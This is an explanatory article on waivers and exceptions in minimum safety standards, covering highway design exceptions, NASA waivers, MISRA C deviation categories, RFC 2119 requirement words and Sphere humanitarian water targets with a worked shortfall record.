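# Waivers and exceptions in minimum safety standards

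## What a waiver is and why safety standards allow them

A minimum safety standard sets the lowest level of safety or protection an activity should have. Most attach a measurable target to that level, such as litres of water per person per day in a refugee camp or feet of paved shoulder beside a traffic lane. Many also provide a way to miss a requirement without breaking the rules. This is usually a waiver, which is an authority's permission not to meet a specific requirement in a specific case. Waivers and similar exceptions are used in road building, aviation, spaceflight, medicine and company reporting, and more recently in rules for artificial intelligence.

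Waivers are common. Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021), in *Unrules*, searched US federal law by computer and found roughly one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. They think the true proportion is higher, because agencies seldom publish individual waivers in the legal sources the search covered.

### A narrow shoulder, step by step

Suppose a highway agency is rebuilding a road that crosses an old bridge. The design manual requires an eight-foot shoulder, but the bridge has room for only five feet. Widening the bridge would cost more than the rest of the job. The missing three feet matter because a shoulder gives drifting drivers room to recover and broken-down cars a place to stop. If the agency builds the narrower shoulder, that is a departure, meaning a case in which someone does not meet a requirement, with or without permission.

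The engineer first has to find out whether the requirement in the manual is binding or only advice. *Mitigation Strategies for Design Exceptions*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, listed 13 "controlling criteria" for the main national network, though the agency has since shortened the list. A designer whose plan does not meet one of these criteria needs a formal design exception, the highway engineers' term for a waiver.

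Shoulder width is a controlling criterion, so the engineer files a request that names the requirement, the place and the size of the shortfall. The engineer also explains why the agency cannot reasonably widen the bridge, how much risk the narrower shoulder adds, and what compensating measure (an added safeguard meant to offset that risk) the agency will put in. In FHWA's example, drivers cannot see far enough ahead to stop in time, and the designer considers lighting or advance warning signs. Expense explains why the agency is asking, but it is not evidence that the bridge will be safe. Hale (2005), in *NASA Internal Memo From Wayne Hale*, similarly told Space Shuttle staff that inconvenience or schedule could not be the main ground for a waiver.

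Someone with the necessary authority must then approve the waiver, and sometimes many people must sign it. At NASA's Armstrong centre, *Waivers and Deviations to Technical Requirements and Standards* (2021) requires signatures from the centre's chief engineer and the chief of the engineering branch responsible for the requirement, among others. If the waiver affects safety, the head of the relevant safety branch and the director of safety must also sign.

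The agency then records the exception, its reasons and the date it expires. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommends in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) that agencies announce how long every waiver lasts, "even if indefinite", and publish written explanations where they can. A fixed end date doesn't suit a bridge with a narrow shoulder, because the shoulder will still be narrow when the waiver expires. The realistic end date is probably the next major reconstruction. End dates suit software better, and NASA's software engineering handbook rules out permanent waivers, partly because a later mission may reuse the code.

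The last step is an audit, done some years later by someone who did not design the road. The auditor checks that the warning signs went up and are still there, and compares the crash record with the prediction in the request. A thorough auditor also looks for narrow shoulders that nobody declared.

Not every system has all six steps. Some require no approval, only a recorded deviation, which is a departure from the standard that the responsible party writes down with the reasons for it.

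### Waivers and their relatives

Six terms cover most of the ground. The American examples in the table come from Coglianese and colleagues.

| Term | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | An authority permits one applicant not to meet a requirement in a stated case | The US communications regulator let Google run a radar-based motion sensor at higher power than its interference rules normally allow |
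| Exemption | A rule leaves a whole class of people or activities outside its reach | In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted ships from certain water-pollution requirements |
| Variance | An authority sets different terms for one applicant, who must then keep to those terms | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may vary a performance standard for a radiological device |
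| Equivalence | The applicant meets the purpose of a requirement by another method and shows that it is at least as safe | Drone operators may depart from certain US flight rules if they show that their alternative is just as safe |
| Derogation | A law lets a government or other body depart from a provision within limits that the law itself lays down | EU law guarantees eleven hours' rest a day, but a member state may derogate for hospital staff who get equivalent rest later |
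| Comply or explain | A company satisfies the rule either by meeting a provision or by publishing its reasons for not meeting it | The UK Corporate Governance Code says that one person should not be both chair and chief executive; a listed company that combines the posts must say why |

The terms overlap, since the drone operators have to show equivalence to receive a waiver. Coglianese and colleagues distinguish exceptions mainly by scope and timing. They call an exception a "carveout" if lawmakers write it into the rule for everyone who qualifies, and a "dispensation" if an official grants it later to a particular applicant. The exemption for ships is a carveout, and Google's waiver is a dispensation. Anyone who qualifies for a carveout can rely on it without asking.

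Usage also varies between institutions. ACUS calls it a waiver when Congress has expressly authorised an agency to excuse someone, and an exemption when the authority is only implied. NASA distinguishes waivers from deviations by timing. Its handbook defines a deviation as a documented release from a requirement before the requirement goes under configuration control, the formal process that fixes a document and tracks every later change to it. A waiver is the same release after that point. Two NASA projects could therefore skip the same software test for the same reason, one under a deviation and the other under a waiver. Elsewhere "deviation" often means any departure from a requirement, so counts of waivers from different organisations may not be comparable.

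### The case for exceptions

The oldest argument for waivers is that a general rule cannot fit every case. A design manual may set one shoulder width for thousands of roads that its writers have never seen. The rule will be over-inclusive, catching cases where compliance achieves little or does harm, and under-inclusive, missing cases that its purpose would cover. Blackhawk's *Equity Outside the Courts* traces the remedy to Aristotle, who used the name equity for the process of correcting law where it fails because it is general. It argues that legislatures and agencies practise equity as well as judges. The law professor Peter Schuck similarly describes an exceptions process as one that frees a person or firm from a valid rule, which creates a conflict between justice as consistent rules and justice as fair treatment of the particular case.

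A second argument for allowing exceptions is that a standard without them may be broken or weakened. Some of the people under the rule cannot comply, or can do so only at a cost far out of proportion to the benefit. Coglianese and colleagues note that rigid enforcement against people who have tried in good faith can damage a rule's legitimacy and, with it, compliance. The highway agency might build the narrow shoulder anyway and keep quiet. Or the people writing the manual, knowing that some bridges have room for only five feet, might set the minimum at five feet everywhere, including on the many roads with space for eight. An exception procedure lets them keep the higher minimum.

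Instead of allowing a waiver, the rule could set a separate width for old bridges. The economic analysis of law helps to decide when that is worth doing, though it uses "standard" in a different sense from "minimum standard". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards, when an adjudicator judges what they did. A rule might list the substances that a factory may not release into the water supply, while a standard would ban "hazardous" releases and leave a court to decide later which substances those were. Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and apply.

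Kaplow (1997) argues in *General Characteristics of Rules* that rules can be as subtle as standards, because how finely a law distinguishes between cases is a separate choice from when it does so. Many safety regulations draw more distinctions than a jury would if asked an open question about safety. Extra detail is worthwhile when the harm differs greatly from case to case and people can easily find out which case they are in. It is also worthwhile when the law will be used often enough to justify the effort of drafting it.

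By this reasoning, a waiver falls somewhere between a rule and a standard. The authority decides after writing the rule but before the applicant builds, so the applicant knows in advance what is allowed, and the authority investigates only the cases that applicants bring to it. Recurring situations therefore belong in the rule itself, and a waiver procedure suits the rare case that nobody foresaw. ACUS likewise advises an agency that has approved many similar waivers to consider revising the regulation.

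### The case against

The main worry about waivers is that they will erode the standard. An official considering a waiver deals with a sympathetic applicant, while the added risk falls later, on people who have probably never heard of the request. Coglianese and colleagues argue that this biases decisions towards granting waivers, because officials give more weight to short-term relief than to long-term harm and because applicants organise better than the people who stand to lose. Their most serious example is the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil-rig explosion. Investigators found that federal officials had routinely exempted deepwater operators from certain requirements, mostly on the testing of blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency. Officials had approved exemptions only days before the accident. Coglianese and colleagues write that the exemptions "appear to have contributed".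 They are right to be cautious, because the timing alone does not establish that a test under the ordinary rules would have prevented the explosion.

Exceptions can also erode a standard when the individual decisions are good. From 1973 to 1981 the US government controlled the price and distribution of petroleum, and it set up an exceptions office as a "safety valve" for firms that the controls hurt disproportionately. ACUS commissioned a study of the office from Schuck and published its own summary in 1983. The office worked fast, and people generally thought its decisions were of high quality. But the department's rule-writers began to leave fundamental policy problems to the office, and in time it was designing much of the system it was supposed to grant exceptions from. It was poorly suited to that job because it examined the hardship of individual firms more closely than the effects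 on consumers or the industry as a whole. These were economic controls, and ACUS itself doubted how far the lessons would transfer. Still, a working exceptions office takes away the pressure to repair a bad rule, whether or not the rule concerns oil.

Favouritism is a separate objection. In 2018 the EPA gave a hardship waiver from renewable-fuel requirements to a large refinery owned by Carl Icahn, who had been an early adviser to President Trump on regulation. Coglianese and colleagues see signs of undue influence in the waivers that refineries received in those years. *Government by Waiver*, an essay in National Affairs, argues that the power to grant waivers is itself a threat to the rule of law, because a firm that needs an official's favour to survive can hardly oppose that official.

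Some US statutes and regulations let an agency waive any provision for "good cause" or on similarly vague grounds, so applicants and the public have little idea which requests will succeed. Withdrawing a waiver can also be unfair. The petroleum office often granted interim relief after a brief hearing, and ACUS found that withdrawing this relief became difficult and possibly unjust once firms had adjusted to it.

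ACUS recommends clear criteria, published reasons and equal treatment of similar applicants, which would address much of this. These measures would not answer the objection in *Government by Waiver*, because even a scrupulous official would still have the power to refuse. They would also do little to prevent erosion, because a hundred well-reasoned waivers can together lower a standard without anyone having decided to lower it.

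### Silent breach, reclassification and rewriting

The highway agency could also build its five-foot shoulder without a waiver and tell nobody, which would be a silent breach. The bridge would be just as narrow, but no one would have weighed the risk, and there might be no warning signs and no file for an auditor to check. Officials sometimes know of a breach and let it pass, which relieves the offender in practice but gives it no written assurance that they will do so next year. ACUS distinguishes a waiver, which excuses someone in advance, from a decision not to enforce, which comes after the violation.

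Reclassification means moving an activity into a category to which the requirement does not apply. The agency might call the job a resurfacing instead of a reconstruction, if the manual's requirements for resurfacing are less demanding. Reclassification can be honest, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it is. When a NASA project asks for relief from a software requirement, reviewers confirm that the project has put its software in the correct class, because requirements differ considerably between classes. The Clean Air Act gave owners of American power plants a related option by applying certain pollution limits only to new or significantly modified plants. According to Coglianese and colleagues, this encouraged owners to keep old plants running when new ones would have been cleaner.

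Another option is to change the manual's minimum to five feet. The bridge would then need no waiver, but the new minimum would apply to every road. Sometimes changing the rule is the right choice. Hale wanted his managers to ask, whenever a waiver seemed justified, whether the requirement was out of date or too strict, though he thought it seldom was. A formal amendment also usually gives the public a chance to comment, which a waiver often does not.

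A fall in the number of waivers is hard to interpret, because people may be complying more or may have found another way to avoid the standard.

### Two questions for the evidence

Raw counts of accidents are not enough to show whether permitted departures cause harm. Most new medical devices in the United States avoid the FDA's full review, many of them through a shorter route for products "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Coglianese and colleagues report that 70% of recalls of high-risk devices from 2005 to 2009 involved products that had taken the shorter route. That figure means little without the share of all high-risk devices that came to market the same way. For the bridge, the useful comparison is with similar bridges that have full shoulders, and perhaps also with the unimproved road that drivers would have kept using if the agency had refused the exception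 and dropped the project.

A file of approved exceptions doesn't include departures from the standard that engineers never declared. Checking whether the approval process captures the departures that occur therefore requires measuring road shoulders in the field. Undeclared departures also affect how far one can trust any finding about harm. If engineers declare the mild shortfalls and hide the bad ones, the declared exceptions will have a good crash record regardless of how many crashes happen on the rest of the network.

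## Grading requirements: which may be departed from and which may not

The highway engineer in the last section first checked whether the manual's shoulder width was binding. Many standards make this clear in advance by grading their requirements. Highway manuals designate certain criteria as controlling, and the Sphere handbook for humanitarian aid separates its standards from the targets attached to them. A more detailed scheme covers software in cars, aircraft and medical devices.

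### Three grades of coding rule

MISRA, a collaboration of manufacturers, suppliers, engineering consultancies and academics, publishes guidelines for writing safety-related software in the programming language C. *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) explains that C is the most used language for such work but leaves hundreds of behaviours not fully defined. A program that relies on one of them may pass its tests and still fail in use. MISRA therefore restricts programmers to a safer part of the language. MISRA's *Frequently asked questions* dates the first edition to 1998 and the current one to March 2025.

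MISRA (2020) puts every guideline in one of three categories. A project may never break a mandatory guideline, and may break a required one only with an approved, written deviation. An advisory guideline is a recommendation to follow as far as is reasonably practical, and a project that breaks one must identify where but doesn't have to justify it. MISRA calls any departure a "violation" and an approved one a "deviation", so a MISRA deviation is a kind of waiver.

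Most MISRA C guidelines are in the middle category, "required". *MISRA C 2025*, a list from SciTools, which sells checking tools, has 22 mandatory guidelines, 154 required and 47 advisory. Suppliers' counts differ slightly, and Parasoft gives a total of 224 rather than 223.

Rule 9.1, which forbids a program to read certain variables before giving them a value, is mandatory, because the program would otherwise use whatever was already in memory. Rule 1.1, which requires a program to obey the grammar of C and stay within the compiler's limits, is only required, although Bagnara and colleagues call it a cornerstone of the scheme. This is probably because software for small devices sometimes needs non-standard extensions to C to control the hardware, whereas no one has a good reason to read an unset variable. A rule's category seems to depend on both how serious a violation would be and whether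 there is ever a good reason for one.

### What a deviation contains

A deviation record names the guideline and describes the circumstances in which breaking it is acceptable. It gives the reason, enough background for a reviewer to understand the technical issue, and any risk assessment and precautions. It must also let a reviewer find every place in the code where the deviation applies.

MISRA accepts four grounds:

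- Breaking the guideline improves the overall quality of the code, for example its speed, and safety and security do not suffer.
- The program needs a compiler extension to reach the hardware.
- Two pieces of code comply separately but violate a guideline when someone combines them.
- The code came from outside the project and its writers never meant it to comply. The project must then show that the violation does not compromise safety or security.

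A designated technical authority must consent to a departure. A departure can't be justified by the developer's convenience, or by a problem that a reasonable alternative in the code would solve.

Many deviations repeat old ones, so MISRA also provides for deviation permits. A permit describes a recurring situation and lists the conditions under which a violation may be justified. A programmer who violates a required guideline still writes a record but can cite the permit for much of the justification. MISRA, the customer or the software supplier may write permits, and MISRA (2021) published a set for common situations. A project does not have to accept a deviation just because a published permit covers it.

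Permits save scarce expert time but reduce scrutiny. In the open-source Bao Project's *MISRA Compliance* procedure, a reviewer checks that a deviation meets the permit's conditions and need not re-examine the justification behind them. The managers who normally approve deviations don't have to sign. This is sensible if the permit was sound, but a mistake in it will recur wherever programmers rely on it.

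### Changing a guideline's category

At the start of a project, the customer and the supplier agree on a re-categorisation plan. At the end, the supplier writes a compliance summary with an entry for each guideline. The category MISRA originally gave each guideline limits what both documents can contain.

| MISRA category | What the project may change it to | Entries the final summary may contain |
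|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Nothing | Compliant |
| Required | Mandatory | Compliant; deviations |
| Advisory | Required, mandatory or disapplied | Compliant; deviations; violations; disapplied |

"Disapplied" means that the project ignores the guideline and does not check for it, and the plan must give the reason. Apart from disapplying a guideline, a project can only make it stricter. A team that is running late therefore cannot escape a required guideline by reclassifying it as advisory.

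MISRA encourages projects to move guidelines into stricter categories. It says there is a compelling case for deviating from only a small number of required guidelines, so a project could treat a high proportion of them as mandatory. It bases this on experience across successive editions and gives no figures.

Code from outside the project needs different treatment because the team often cannot change it. For example, a customer may make a guideline mandatory for new code but leave it as required for a purchased library. The library's plan still cannot give a guideline a less strict category than MISRA does.

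MISRA can lower a category itself when it revises the guidelines. LDRA's *MISRA C 2025* (2025) counts one newly disapplied guideline in the latest edition, and Qt identifies it as the rule that a function should have a single point of exit. Qt adds that the safety standards IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 still encourage comparable measures, so some projects may have to keep following the rule.

### One violation, from the code to the compliance claim

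MISRA's sample record concerns engine software that repeatedly multiplies two 16-bit numbers and stores the answer as a 32-bit number. Rule 10.6, a required guideline, forbids storing the result of a calculation in a wider type than its operands, because a reader may not know whether the calculation uses the narrower or the wider type. To comply, the programmer explicitly converts both numbers to 32 bits before multiplying them.

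In this project, the conversion makes the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, use a slow multiplication routine that can take 100 processor cycles. Without the conversion, the compiler uses a one-cycle instruction that gives the same answer. The slow routine cannot meet a ten-microsecond deadline, and missing that deadline could cause the vehicle to exceed its legal limit on hydrocarbon emissions.

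The record lists the alternatives and their drawbacks. The clock speed would have to increase tenfold, which the processor cannot support. A new processor would cost about $250,000 and delay the project. The only other compiler is unsupported and not good enough, and the current compiler's vendor will not support changes to its multiplication routine. The record also puts the commercial consequences of the car missing its emissions target at more than $10 million. It identifies no added risk and requires no extra testing, on the grounds that both versions of the code produce the same result.

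The software team leader signs the request on 14 March 2015, and the engineering director approves it on 12 April. The deviation covers only this type of calculation, and ten numbered tags mark where it occurs. A matching permit sets narrow conditions for later use, including exactly two 16-bit operands and no arithmetic except multiplication.

The programmer then puts the multiplication into a macro, a named piece of code that the compiler copies in wherever the name appears. The macro also turns off the checking tool's warning. Using a macro here breaks a second guideline, a violation noted in the record. The comment beside the macro cites deviation R_00102, but the record is numbered D_00102. This is presumably a misprint, but in a real project an auditor could end up looking for a file that doesn't exist.

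The compliance summary now has to say "deviations" for Rule 10.6, even if the rest of the program follows the rule. The project can still claim MISRA compliance if it has met the other requirements, but not if even one of the ten places lacks an approved deviation, because "violations" is not a permitted entry for a required guideline. The customer receives the deviation records along with the summary, but someone told only that the software is "MISRA compliant" would not know about the exception.

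Annotations for approved violations also have to be kept up to date. Bao Project warns that if programmers change or delete the offending lines but leave the old annotation in place, it may hide a new violation that nobody has approved.

### What SHOULD demands

Internet specifications use a simpler scale. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), usually known as RFC 2119, defines their capitalized requirement words. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while MAY marks something optional. A product that omits an optional feature must still work with products that include it.

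SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore the requirement in particular circumstances, but disliking the extra work is not enough. Anyone who ignores it must first understand the full implications and weigh them carefully. Suppose a specification says that a sensor SHOULD encrypt its readings, and a manufacturer wants to use a cheaper chip that is too weak to do it. The manufacturer has to work out who could intercept the readings and what they could do with them, then decide whether the cheaper chip is worth the risk.

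Bradner requires the manufacturer only to think the decision through, not to record its reasoning, ask permission or tell the buyer. SHOULD therefore requires more deliberation than a MISRA advisory guideline but leaves less evidence, because a MISRA project must identify its advisory violations. An outsider who finds the sensor unencrypted cannot tell whether the manufacturer considered the decision or never read the specification.

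Bradner partly recognises the difficulty. He warns that the security effects of ignoring a requirement may be very subtle, and asks authors to explain them because most readers did not take part in the discussions behind the specification. Without an explanation, readers cannot easily weigh the implications of ignoring a rule.

The same word can also have different force in different standards. Bradner treats SHALL as a synonym for MUST. MISRA's Rule 10.6 also uses "shall", yet a project may deviate from it. A reader has to check how a standard defines its terms before deciding that a requirement is absolute.

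### Obligation and level

MISRA and Bradner grade requirements by how strictly each one must be followed. A standard can instead grade them by level, with each level giving more protection than the last. AI developers who set graded goals in their safety frameworks face the same choice.

Suppose the highway agency rated its bridges from one to three, with three feet of shoulder for level one, five for level two and eight for level three. The old bridge with its five-foot shoulder would be a level-two bridge, and the engineer would not file a request or give reasons. Under grading by obligation, the same shortfall leads to a recorded deviation with a justification and perhaps a warning sign.

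The ladder gives credit for partial protection, and the agency has less reason to hide a shortfall because a lower rating is not a breach. But a rating does not show why the bridge falls short or whether anyone could have done better, and it prompts no compensating measure. If the levels cover several features at once, a single grade also may not show which feature is missing.

A ladder also has no minimum until someone chooses one. If the government decides that every bridge on the main network must reach level three, the old bridge is again in breach and the agency again needs a waiver. MISRA's compliance summary partly combines the two methods. It reports one of four results for each guideline, but the guideline's category determines which results are acceptable.

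### Too many absolute rules, or too few

If the customer in the engine example had made Rule 10.6 mandatory from the start, the team could not have obtained a deviation. It could have asked to reopen the plan, paid for a new processor, or left the fast code in place and switched off the warning without telling anyone.

Making a rule mandatory rules out permitted departures from it, but does not make violations easier to find. Checking catches some undeclared violations. Amilon (2026), in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, notes that checking tools commonly report the category of each violation they find, so a customer with the source code can run the check again. But some suppliers deliver only the finished program, and some rules can be broken in ways that no tool reliably detects. Mandatory Rule 9.1 is an example, because when one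 part of a program passes an unset variable to another, a tool may be unable to tell whether the second part sets it.

Obeying strict rules can also cause harm. MISRA warns that late changes made to comply can easily introduce defects, and that rewriting code with a good track record may be riskier than leaving it alone.

A standard can also have too few binding rules. A MISRA project can disapply every advisory guideline and still claim compliance, provided it documents its reasons. If all the guidelines were advisory, a project could claim compliance without checking any of them. Even required guidelines protect people only if someone is willing to refuse bad requests to deviate. MISRA says that without a disciplined process, the freedom to deviate is easy to abuse, which at worst compromises safety or security. Its editions before 2012 had no mandatory category, so projects could in principle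 deviate from any guideline.

MISRA leaves the balance between the supplier's flexibility and the customer's control to the contract. In one of its examples, the supplier writes its own deviations and the customer reviews them at milestones, which risks expensive rework if the customer objects. In the other, most guidelines are mandatory and any deviation must fit a permit agreed beforehand. This gives the customer more control but can delay the work when an unforeseen case appears. MISRA considers both approaches valid and offers no data on which produces safer code or more hidden violations, so the case for a large middle category rests on engineering judgement.

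### When to refuse every waiver

If a requirement admits no waiver, an activity that cannot meet it has to stop. Irreversible harm is one possible reason to go that far, since an audit cannot repair it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that an irreversible decision has an extra disadvantage, because it removes the chance to act on what people learn later. But they wanted decision-makers to take this disadvantage into account, which is different from forbidding the decision. Most safety requirements exist partly to prevent deaths, so a ban on waivers wherever the harm is irreversible would rule out almost all waivers, including the one for the narrow shoulder.

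Another possible test is harm to people who have not consented. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which judges set out at the trial of Nazi doctors, makes a subject's voluntary consent to an experiment "absolutely essential". Bradner's much more modest advice also helps protect outsiders. He reserves absolute terms for what products need to work together and for behaviour that could cause harm, such as excessive retransmission of data. In both cases, one manufacturer's choice can disrupt other people's equipment. But lack of consent is too broad a test for most public safety rules, since drivers do not consent to the design of each bridge they cross.

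A better test is whether any measure could compensate for the departure. The engineer can estimate the effect of the bridge's three missing feet and put up a sign, but Bagnara and colleagues explain that once a program reads an unset variable "anything can happen", so there is no definite risk to offset. They do not propose this as a general test for waivers, and MISRA does not apply it consistently. Rule 1.3 bans undefined behaviour in general but is only a required guideline, perhaps because a particular compiler may define what the language leaves open.

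It also matters whether everyone can comply. A programmer can satisfy Rule 9.1 by giving each variable a starting value, which usually takes very little effort, so an honest team has almost no reason to break the rule in secret. An absolute requirement is much harder to defend when some people cannot meet it and stopping the activity would also be dangerous, for example if closing the old bridge would cut off the only road to a hospital.

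## Explaining a shortfall without asking permission

An aid agency that cannot bring enough water to a refugee camp can hardly stop delivering what it has, and there may be no authority to ask for a waiver. The Sphere Handbook, a widely used set of minimum standards for humanitarian aid, lets the agency continue below the minimum if it explains the gap and tries to limit the harm. Companies listed in the UK have a similar choice under "comply or explain", and researchers have measured the quality of their explanations.

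### The layers of a Sphere standard

Aid organisations and the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement founded Sphere in 1997. The fourth edition of its handbook, published in 2018, covers water and sanitation, food, shelter and health. Its standards are voluntary, so an agency can depart from them without anyone's approval. Each standard has further layers of detail, shown here for water supply.

| Layer | Water supply example | May an agency adapt it? |
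|---|---|---|
| Standard | People have fair and affordable access to enough safe water for drinking and domestic use | No |
| Key action | Work with residents and others to place water points where everyone can reach them safely | Yes, key actions are suggestions |
| Key indicator | Average volume of water that households use for drinking and hygiene | Yes, to suit the place and the phase of the crisis |
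| Target | At least 15 litres per person per day | Yes, but the agency should agree the change with others and report the shortfall |
| Guidance note | In the acute phase of a drought, 7.5 litres may be appropriate for a short time | It is advice on how to apply the other layers |

Sphere bases its standards on a right to life with dignity and holds that they apply in every crisis. An agency therefore cannot drop the requirement for sufficient water, but it can argue about how many litres are sufficient.

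The Handbook is not entirely clear about how much a missed target matters. It defines a target as the measurable minimum below which an agency is not meeting the standard. But it also says that agencies can conform to Sphere without meeting every indicator, and its guidance note on drought allows half the usual amount of water. An agency supplying nine litres in a drought could therefore conclude that it had failed under the definition but not under the guidance note.

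### What an agency should do about a gap

If an agency cannot meet a standard, either for everyone or for one group, Sphere asks it to investigate why and explain what would have to change. The agency should then assess the harm, including risks to public health and people's safety, and work with other agencies and the affected people to reduce it. It should document these steps, report the shortfall widely, and use it to press for more money or better access.

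*Operationalising Sphere* (Yagan and Kumaim, 2025), a guide published by Sphere, adds that the report should give the reason the agency could not meet the minimum at that stage, the extra resources it would need, and how long it would take to reach the standard once it had them. A shortened, illustrated edition of the Handbook (Sphere, 2026) repeats the duty to explain.

These duties cover much of what the highway engineer has to put in a request for a design exception. The main difference is that nobody can refuse. Under Sphere, agencies should agree any reduction in a minimum collectively, which provides some scrutiny. But the other agencies may welcome a lower figure because they are short of money or lorries themselves.

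### Nine litres a day

Suppose 10,000 people live in a camp and lorries deliver 90,000 litres of water a day, or nine litres per person. The 15-litre target would require 150,000 litres, so the camp is 60,000 litres short every day.

Nine litres a day is enough to keep most people alive. Sphere estimates that a person needs 2.5 to 3 litres a day for drinking and food, 2 to 6 for hygiene and 3 to 6 for basic cooking, for a total of 7.5 to 15. Families with nine litres per person would probably wash less, and some might fetch more water from an unsafe river.

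The average may also hide a worse shortfall for some residents. Sphere warns agencies not to simply divide the water delivered by the number of people, and recommends household surveys and discussions with residents. If the half of the camp nearest the taps uses 12 litres each, only six litres each remain for the other half, which is below Sphere's range even though the average is still nine.

Meeting Sphere's other water targets doesn't guarantee enough water either. Sphere allows up to 250 people per tap, assuming that a tap delivers 7.5 litres a minute for about eight hours a day. Running continuously for eight hours, a tap would supply 3,600 litres, or 14.4 litres per person. A camp of 10,000 people with 40 taps would therefore meet the target for taps but just miss the one for volume.

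A record of the kind Sphere wants might look like this. The details are invented.

| Entry | What the agency writes |
|---|---|
| Shortfall | We deliver 90,000 litres a day for 10,000 people, an average of 9 litres against a target of 15. Our household survey of 3 May found that families in the northern blocks use about 6 litres per person. |
| Reason | We can pay for nine lorry loads of 10,000 litres a day. The borehole that should have supplied the rest turned out to be salty. |
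| Likely harm | We expect more diarrhoea and skin infections. Women and girls from the northern blocks already walk to the river after dark. |
| Measures in place | We have put a storage tank and extra taps in the northern blocks, and we bring water to people who cannot queue. We are chlorinating river water and handing out soap. The clinic counts diarrhoea cases every week. |
| Needed to close the gap | Six more lorry loads a day, which could start within a week of funding, until we finish a second borehole in about two months. |
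| Targets | 12 litres by 20 May and 15 litres by 10 June. The long-term target remains at least 15. |
| Agreement | The other water agencies and the residents' committee discussed these targets on 4 May. The committee asked us to supply the northern blocks first, and we have agreed. |
| Publication | We have posted the ration, the delivery times and the way to complain at every tap, in the residents' languages. Donors and the other agencies have this record. |

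The river water may not meet Sphere's quality standard even after treatment. But Sphere puts quantity before quality when an agency cannot achieve both, because water of intermediate quality still prevents dehydration and helps prevent diarrhoea.

The agency could also remove the shortfall on paper by describing the situation as an acute drought and adopting the 7.5-litre figure. The camp would then need only 75,000 litres a day and would have 15,000 to spare. Sphere also suggests that 50 litres may be the minimum acceptable amount in a middle-income city, where the same population would need 500,000 litres. The size of any shortfall therefore depends heavily on the target, and the agency that has to meet the target has a large part in choosing it.

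Yagan and Kumaim try to prevent this by separating long-term from short-term targets. An agency sets the long-term target with the affected people, based on what they need to live with dignity, and must not lower it because it lacks money or access. The short-term target is what the agency can realistically deliver in the next phase. In their example, a population needs 75 litres each, but the agency can manage only ten in the coming week. If it delivers ten, it has met its target for the week, but it is still below the standard and should raise the target as soon as it can.

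### Lowered targets in the field

Yagan and Kumaim describe several responses in which agencies set water targets below Sphere's minimums. In one area of the Democratic Republic of Congo, the organisation BIFERD began with a target of 7.5 litres per person and later raised it to 15. Agencies in Pakistan and northern Syria also began with lower targets because resources were scarce. In Pakistan, the 2022 floods had disrupted the water supply. Norwegian Church Aid installed handpumps for drinking water in areas where the groundwater was brackish, and women helped to choose the sites.

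Haiti is a more difficult case. After the 2010 earthquake, agencies worked to different standards for food and water. Some camps received so much aid that residents sold the surplus, while others did not get the basics. The aid often exceeded what local people were used to before the earthquake, and agencies found it hard to close camps whose residents could not afford the same services elsewhere. The agencies agreed to lower their targets across all sectors. According to Yagan and Kumaim, they still met the standards.

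A common target may have helped move supplies from camps with a surplus to those without enough. But what poor people are used to can be too little for good health, and a target based on it may continue that deprivation. The current Handbook suggests another way to deal with tension between a camp and its neighbours, by also offering services to the surrounding community. Yagan and Kumaim give neither the new targets nor any illness rates from before and after the change, so their account doesn't show whether the change did harm.

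Practitioners supplied these examples to Sphere as lessons for others, so they probably favour cases that went well. They show agencies openly lowering targets, sometimes for lack of resources and once to match local conditions, but not how often agencies do so without telling anyone or how often a temporary target becomes permanent. Yagan and Kumaim allow targets below the minimum "for a short period only" but do not specify how long that is.

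A government can reduce this freedom by making the standards binding. Ecuador did so through ministerial resolutions that made Sphere a mandatory part of its disaster response.

### Do the numbers help?

People have argued about Sphere's minimums since the first editions. In *Does the Humanitarian Sector Use Evidence-informed Standards?*, Frison (2018) identifies two main early criticisms. One was that Sphere emphasised technical standards at the expense of accountability and protecting people from harm, and failed to connect its minimums to human rights. The other was that "one size does not fit all", because many crises need an adaptive and creative response.

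Frison also looked for evidence behind the 159 indicators in the 2011 edition, using a collection of studies on health work in humanitarian crises. Only 14 had even partial support. A lack of studies does not make a number wrong, and Sphere has revised the Handbook since. But an agency that wants to depart from a target will often find it hard to say how much extra illness to expect.

Sphere tells its critics that people misuse the numbers when they treat them as the standard. Sphere's *Standards vs. Targets Learning Activity Guide for Trainers* (2022) illustrates this with cartoons of people trying to see a landscape over a wall. In this imaginary example, the standard is that everyone can view the landscape safely, and the target is one crate per person to stand on. A crate doesn't help someone in a wheelchair, and the number of crates needed depends on the height of the wall, so a group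 can meet the target without meeting the standard. Sphere calls pursuing targets instead of standards a "potentially harmful error" because it assumes that people with equal rights also have equal needs.

Other critics consider global standards unhelpful in places where nobody can meet them. Yagan and Kumaim answer that standards matter most there, because they give agencies a goal and a way to measure progress.

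The distinction between standards and targets is a good answer to people who apply the numbers mechanically, but it does not explain why the target is 15 litres and not 12 or 20. Sphere describes the figure as established practice, a weaker claim than saying that research supports it. Even an approximate number is useful in an exception system, though. Without it, the agency in the example could call its nine litres "sufficient in context", and donors would not know that the camp needed another 60,000 litres a day.

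Some of Sphere's numbers also deserve more deference than others. Sphere sets a target of vaccinating 95% of children aged six months to 15 years against measles, which will spread among unvaccinated children whatever the local customs are. The right amount of water depends much more on climate, cooking and washing habits. MISRA grades its coding rules by how far users may depart from them, but Sphere does not grade its targets this way, though its shortened 2026 edition advises readers to consult the full Handbook before using any of its numbers.

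### How British companies explain themselves

The UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) maintains, sets out how company boards should work. Listed companies publish their explanations for departing from it every year, so researchers can count and compare them. This evidence can show whether people give proper reasons when nobody has to approve them, but not whether comply or explain keeps anyone physically safe, because the Code's provisions concern directors and committees.

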